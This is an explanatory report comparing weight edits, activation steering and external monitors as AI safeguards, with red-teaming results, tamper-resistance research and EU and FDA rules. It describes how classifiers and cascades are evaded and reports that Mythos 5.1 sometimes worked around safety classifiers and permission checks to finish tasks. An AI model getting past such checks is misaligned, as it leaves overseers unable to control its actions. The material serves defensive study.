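Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are monitors trained on machine-written examples based on written rules about what to block. The first version checked prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with classifiers that read each answer alongside its prompt, then reduced the compute the system needed in two steps. In the final version, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate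 language model. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

Red-teamers, offered rewards of up to $35,000, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
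|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, but the evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker because it rests on one successful high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that the new approach helps.

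No one in the program got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. The same had been true of the two-classifier cascade until experts outside the program broke it with automated tools and a great deal of effort. A safeguard that survives a bounty program is therefore hard to break but may still be breakable.

Evading a monitor can also make a model's answers less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They caution that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

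### What happened with Fable 5

Anthropic has since used the same design to guard more capable models, with many more false alarms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at Fable 5's launch in June 2026 that, on average, less than 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard. That figure is an upper limit, and it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers++ refused, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects.

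According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set its classifiers to block many more harmless requests than at any earlier launch, so that an attack that got slightly past the boundary would still reach only low-risk material.

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor, since every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

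The episode shows the main advantage of an external monitor. Fable 5 was available only as a hosted service, so a single new classifier protected every copy within three weeks without changing the model's weights.

People disagree about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny's posts didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. The industry has no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, though Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

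The most detailed recent results are for Fable 5.1. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports three outside tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws and never got a working one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it succeeded with help from a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps.
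- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 queries, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

These are good results for a public model, though Anthropic selected what to report and each test had limited time. The sessions with a second model also suggest that any monitor is limited to the requests sent to its own system. Anthropic expects that weaker models would have managed about as well unaided. In November, Anthropic kept the arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

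### Fine-tuning through a provider

When a customer supplies fine-tuning examples and the provider trains and hosts the model, a weight edit is the most vulnerable of the three methods. Routine fine-tuning can undo the edit by accident, and a customer who wants to remove it can choose training examples for that purpose.

The provider still controls the software around the model, so it can apply its steering vectors and monitors to every customer's version, though they may work less well on those versions. Even ordinary fine-tuning often weakened the probes in Duan's tests, and a customer who was trying to weaken a probe might weaken it more.

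A monitor that reads text avoids this problem, since training the model doesn't change a separate classifier. But the customer could train the model to write in a form that the classifier doesn't recognize. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Youstra and colleagues (2025) on protecting fine-tuning services, which found that probes defended better than language models against one class of disguised attacks. A provider therefore has reason to use both probes and text monitors. It could also run the conversation through the original model and apply the original probe there, though this would require running a second model.

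The provider can also try to stop an attack by screening the training examples and by testing the finished model before the customer uses it. There is much less public evidence about how well any of this works against malicious customers than about how well defenses work against prompt attacks.

### When someone else holds the weights

Only a change to the weights can offer any protection against someone who holds them, and further training can remove that protection. The thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show that many people are willing to remove refusals. Unlearning doesn't solve the problem if it only hides knowledge instead of removing it.

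Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes harder to remove. During training, the developer imitates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In outline, the aim is to minimize

harm after the simulated attack + λ × loss of ordinary ability

where λ sets how much the developer cares about keeping the model useful. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends this approach by scaling up the simulated attacks.

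Defenses against tampering have so far held up much less well in independent tests than in the original papers. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that studies of these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred. One pass through 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 313 steps, which is a modest job for anyone with the hardware to fine-tune the model.

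One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train only against attacks they have thought of, while anyone with the weights can try others. To make comparisons more systematic, *TamperBench* tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering.

The value of protecting a hosted model also depends on what people can download instead. *TamperBench* says the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. A monitor on a closed model may therefore do more to delay access to a dangerous ability than to prevent it.

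### Can a model detect that someone is steering it?

Steering would be a less dependable control if models could detect and counteract it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when someone had added a steering vector and which concept it represented. The best model detected steering 95.5% of the time on concepts left out of its training, with no false alarms on unsteered runs.

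Detecting steering didn't help the models resist it. After the training, steering affected their answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points more than before. Their compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench rose by 22 points.

This is good evidence that models can learn to detect steering, but it doesn't show that they do so without training. How well the models detected a new type of vector also depended closely on how similar its direction was to those of the training vectors, so a very different vector could go undetected.

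The finding matters more for testing than for control. When researchers use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they can't assume the model won't detect the steering.

Models sometimes get around external safeguards in other ways. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish users' tasks. Together with a related problem, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

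### When layers multiply and when they don't

Since no single safeguard is reliable, companies combine several. If three layers miss shares m₁, m₂ and m₃ of attacks, and their failures are independent, then

share that gets past all three = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Three layers that each miss 10% would together miss only 0.1%.

This arithmetic fails when layers share blind spots. If each layer still misses 10% of attacks, but half of those misses are attacks that no layer can detect, two layers together miss 5.3% instead of 1%, and three miss 5.0% instead of 0.1%. The third layer adds almost nothing, even though it catches 90% of attacks when tested alone.

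It therefore helps to combine layers that work in different ways. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This supports using both activations and text, but lower correlation does not make their failures independent. The researchers also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for cases that every layer misses.

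The two layers of a cascade aren't independent. In the Gemini design, any request that the probe scores below τ₁ goes through without the language model checking it, so an attack that gets a score below τ₁ bypasses the whole system. Lowering τ₁ reduces this risk but sends more traffic to the language model, which uses more compute than the probe.

Repeated attempts also make circumvention more likely. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Safeguards that act on accounts over time are therefore useful even if they never block an individual answer. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response and security for the weights alongside its real-time classifiers.

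Changes to the weights are useful as one layer of defense. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of plainly harmful requests without a system prompt or monitors, and to 99.5% with the system prompt used on Claude.ai. The grading was strict and counted some answers that discouraged drug use as failures because they included practical details. These requests were not jailbreaks, so the figures show how combining two layers reduces ordinary failures, not how well the layers resist circumvention.

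Layers of defense can also fail together for reasons unrelated to prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could be as effective as a jailbreak, even with a perfect classifier. Stealing the weights is the extreme case, since it removes every external layer.

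## Which method fits which deployment and legal setting

Developers can rarely choose freely among the three methods. A company that rents access to a model can't edit its weights, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't run a monitor on the computers of people who download them. The setting also affects which criterion matters most, and in some settings the law adds duties that depend on how someone changes the model.

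| Setting | Who can edit the weights | Who can steer | Who can run a monitor | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | The developer | The developer | The developer | Resistance to circumvention |
| Open-weight release | The publisher, then every holder | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Whether the change comes with the file |
| Business using someone else's model | The business, if it has the weights | The business, if it runs the model | The business, at least on text | Access, then cost |
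| Medical device | The manufacturer, within its authorization | The same | The same | Evidence that the changed device is safe |
| Urgent fix | Whoever holds the weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the product | Time to a safe state |

### A hosted frontier model that people could misuse

A single successful attack could help someone build a weapon, so the developer needs a monitor, the safeguard with the best record against determined attackers. It should be backed by refusals trained into the weights and by strong security for the weights. Steering has a smaller role, but it is useful in testing before release and could provide a milder response than blocking when the monitor's result is uncertain.

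Anthropic has gone further and made the release of new models depend on its monitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the passage that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

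This is a separate decision from the delay in Johnson's headline. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. Better security also protects the monitors indirectly, since stolen weights come without them.

The pause is good evidence that Anthropic, a leading developer, treats its monitors as a condition of release, because holding back a finished model costs money. It is weaker evidence about how good the monitors have to be, because the quoted passage gives no error rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell when Anthropic has met its own standard.

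A monitor doesn't exempt the developer from regulation. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), safeguards don't take a model out of this category, but the developer can count them toward its duty to reduce the risk.

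The answer would change if the weights leaked, or if people could download an equally capable model without safeguards. It would also change for a model too weak to give serious help with weapons, because the harm to users from false alarms might then outweigh the monitor's benefit.

### What steering and monitoring cost to run

Cost affects how much traffic a monitor can check. Take a model with 70 billion weights and activation vectors of 8,192 entries, which needs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token. The extra arithmetic is approximately:

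| Addition | Extra operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit of the same shape | 0 | 0% |
| Steering vector at one layer | 8,192 | 0.00001% |
| Activation capping at 16 layers | Up to 260,000 | 0.0004% |
| Text monitor with 8 billion weights, checking everything | 8 billion | 11% |
| The same monitor, checking 5.5% of traffic | 440 million on average | 0.6% |

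The last row uses the share of traffic that the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ passed to a larger classifier. The probe itself adds about as little overhead as a steering vector.

These figures count arithmetic operations, not measured delays. Steering can take longer than its arithmetic suggests if the serving software isn't built for it. A monitor that has to approve text before the user sees it adds waiting time, however little it computes. A company should therefore time its own serving software with and without the steering or monitor, at the number of simultaneous requests it expects.

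### An open-weight release

A publisher should put the behavior it wants into the model's weights, by fine-tuning or a tested edit, because only a change stored there is certain to reach everyone who downloads the model. It can also supply a steering vector and a monitor for businesses that want to use the model responsibly. None of this will stop someone determined to remove the safeguards.

A license could forbid users to remove a safety edit, but that would probably put the publisher's open-source exemption under the AI Act at risk. The Act exempts publishers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, as long as the model doesn't have systemic risk. On the European Commission's reading, a license qualifies only if it lets anyone alter the model without restriction. Publishers may include proportionate terms against dangerous uses,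 but a ban on removing a safety edit restricts alteration rather than use. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, gives a similar warning about adding contractual limits to open-source licenses.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to require a provider to recall a model from the market, but regulators, like publishers, can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

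If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, the publisher should host it rather than release the weights. The choice of method matters much less if an unedited version is already public, because anyone who dislikes the edit can use that version. For a harmless change such as a house style, a LoRA add-on may be better than an edited model, since users can decide whether to load it.

### A business adapting a model it doesn't own

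An insurance company might want a model to answer claims questions briefly and in the company's own tone. If it uses the model through a provider's API, it can write instructions, check inputs and outputs, and perhaps fine-tune the model. It can use activation steering only if the provider offers it. It makes sense to try a prompt first, add a text monitor for topics the company must avoid, and pay for fine-tuning only if tests show that the prompt isn't enough.

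If the company runs an open-weight model itself, it can use any of the methods. LoRA is a reasonable choice for a stable style when the company has plenty of examples. Steering makes more sense when examples are scarce or when departments want different settings. The company should also read its license, because Orrick suggests that providers restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do and make the customer cover any fines that its changes bring on the provider.

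Businesses may worry that changing a model will make them legally responsible for it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines make someone who modifies a model its new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the compute used for the modification has to exceed a third of the compute used to train the original:

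compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

If the business can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. The Commission approximates training compute as 6 × weights × training tokens. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning all its weights once on 262,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/38,000 of the threshold. The business would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross it.

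Even a business that crossed the threshold would usually have to document only its modification and the new training data. But if it modified a model with systemic risk, it would take on the full duties for such models and have to notify the Commission.

The test is a poor guide to modifications that use little compute but have large effects. For example, an edit that requires almost no compute can remove a model's refusals, which could plausibly change its systemic risk. The Commission reasons that a modification above the threshold will probably make a significant difference, but this doesn't imply that one below it won't. The Commission also sets an indicative compute threshold for which models count as general-purpose, and states that a model below it can exceptionally qualify. It calls the threshold for modifiers "indicative" too, but gives no matching exception.

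The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more reassuring to businesses than the guidelines because it describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, as if that were the whole test. Both documents say that the guidelines aren't binding, that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A business that weakens a model's safeguards would be unwise to rely on the compute figure alone.

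In a footnote, the Commission says that control of the weights may also help determine who has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through a provider's interface as an example. A customer who supplies training examples while the provider keeps the weights may therefore not count as the modifier.

The European Commission's official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to July 18, 2025. A July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), instead gives two dates in 2026, so the Commission may have reissued the text. The update reports the same 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. Enforcement has begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on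 August 24, 2026.

### Part of the model, or of the system around it?

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that contain them. A weight edit changes the model. The Commission's passages on modification and on counting compute don't mention steering vectors or monitors, so their status is open to interpretation.

A monitor that reads text seems to be part of the system rather than the model, because it is a separate program that leaves the model's weights and activations unchanged. Training the monitor probably doesn't count as training the model, since the Commission excludes compute spent on auxiliary models such as reward models. A monitor seems comparable, though the Commission doesn't list it.

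Steering is harder to classify. One could treat it as a change to the system because the weights stay the same and the vector is in the serving code. For models without systemic risk, the Commission also counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, and steering does not update the model's original parameters.

On the other hand, changing a model's activations at runtime may also count as modifying the model. The Commission regards fine-tuning as only one way to modify a model, and its main test concerns what the model can do. Removing a direction after every block gives the same outputs as an edit to the weights, and adding a constant vector is equivalent to adding a bias term, which is a parameter. It would be odd if a business could avoid a legal duty by moving the same calculation from the model file to the serving code. This seems the better argument, but courts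 are not bound to accept it.

The answer makes little practical difference to most businesses today, because building a steering vector uses far too little compute to reach the threshold. It could matter more for "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or education, where a business can't avoid regulation by calling steering a change to the system. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that responsibility can also shift to someone who modifies a high-risk system. A business in one of these fields should record a steering vector as carefully as a weight edit.

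### A medical device

A manufacturer of software that summarizes patient records for doctors needs the method whose effect it can test most thoroughly before release. Even a change in the length of the summaries could remove an allergy warning.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the first final version of the guidance for AI devices, from December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

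- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. The guidance applies to all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo classification for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

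The FDA's summary refers to modifications of the device and doesn't single out weights, steering or monitors. On that wording, the distinction between model and system matters much less than it does in the EU, because the device includes the model, the steering code and the monitor. A new alarm threshold could need as much justification as new weights.

The methods differ in how easily a manufacturer can describe a change in advance. A plan for a monitor might, for example, allow the threshold to move between 0.4 and 0.6, require testing on a fixed set of records after each move, and estimate how many more false alarms doctors would see. A plan for steering should list exact strengths instead of a range, given Hewitt's results. For fine-tuning, the manufacturer can't list the new weights beforehand, but it can specify the training procedure, the source of new data and the tests the model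 has to pass.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of dangerous summaries, the manufacturer needs 59 independent cases without a miss. To show that it catches at least 99%, the manufacturer needs 299. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test after retraining the model.

The best combination for this device is therefore a fixed set of tested weights, with a monitor that sends doubtful summaries to a doctor and logs each alarm. Steering is harder to justify unless it clearly outperforms fine-tuning in the manufacturer's own tests, or hospitals need different settings from the same device and the manufacturer can test every one.

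Mayer Brown reports that medical devices remain under the EU AI Act's full high-risk rules, which will apply to safety components in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, supervising another system is a safety function, so a monitor in a medical device could itself be a regulated safety component. Systems already in use by the 2028 deadline come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear from Mayer Brown's account whether adding a steering vector or changing a threshold would count as a significant change.

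### An urgent fix to a live product

When a live product starts to misbehave, the operator needs to limit the harm before looking for a lasting repair. If the fault arrived with a recent update, the safest fix is to roll back to the last working version. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o, so the operator may need a faster measure in the meantime.

The best temporary measure depends on whether the fault is confined to one subject. If a model has begun giving dangerous advice about one drug, the operator can use a text monitor to block that subject within hours, and the false alarms will affect few users. Flattery can appear in a conversation about any subject, so the operator needs to change the prompt or use a steering vector instead.

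Steering is fast only if the operator has prepared for it. Building a vector can take minutes, but finding the right strength and checking for side effects takes much longer. A company could prepare vectors for a few predictable faults, such as flattery, excessive length and needless refusals, and retest them after every model update. Without that preparation, a prompt is the better emergency tool because engineers can read it and know roughly what to expect.

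A weight edit should usually come last. Once the company understands the fault, it can recompute its combined edit from the original weights and test the result before release. The edit should come earlier if the fault is in an open-weight model, because a corrected file is then the only fix the publisher can offer to everyone.

Under EU law, a provider can repair its own model quickly, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A fix therefore doesn't create a new model that needs its own paperwork, but the provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, report serious incidents. A medical device manufacturer has less freedom, since a fix outside its authorized plan may need a new application to the FDA. The manufacturer should therefore include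 likely emergency measures, such as a stricter alarm threshold, in the plan from the start.
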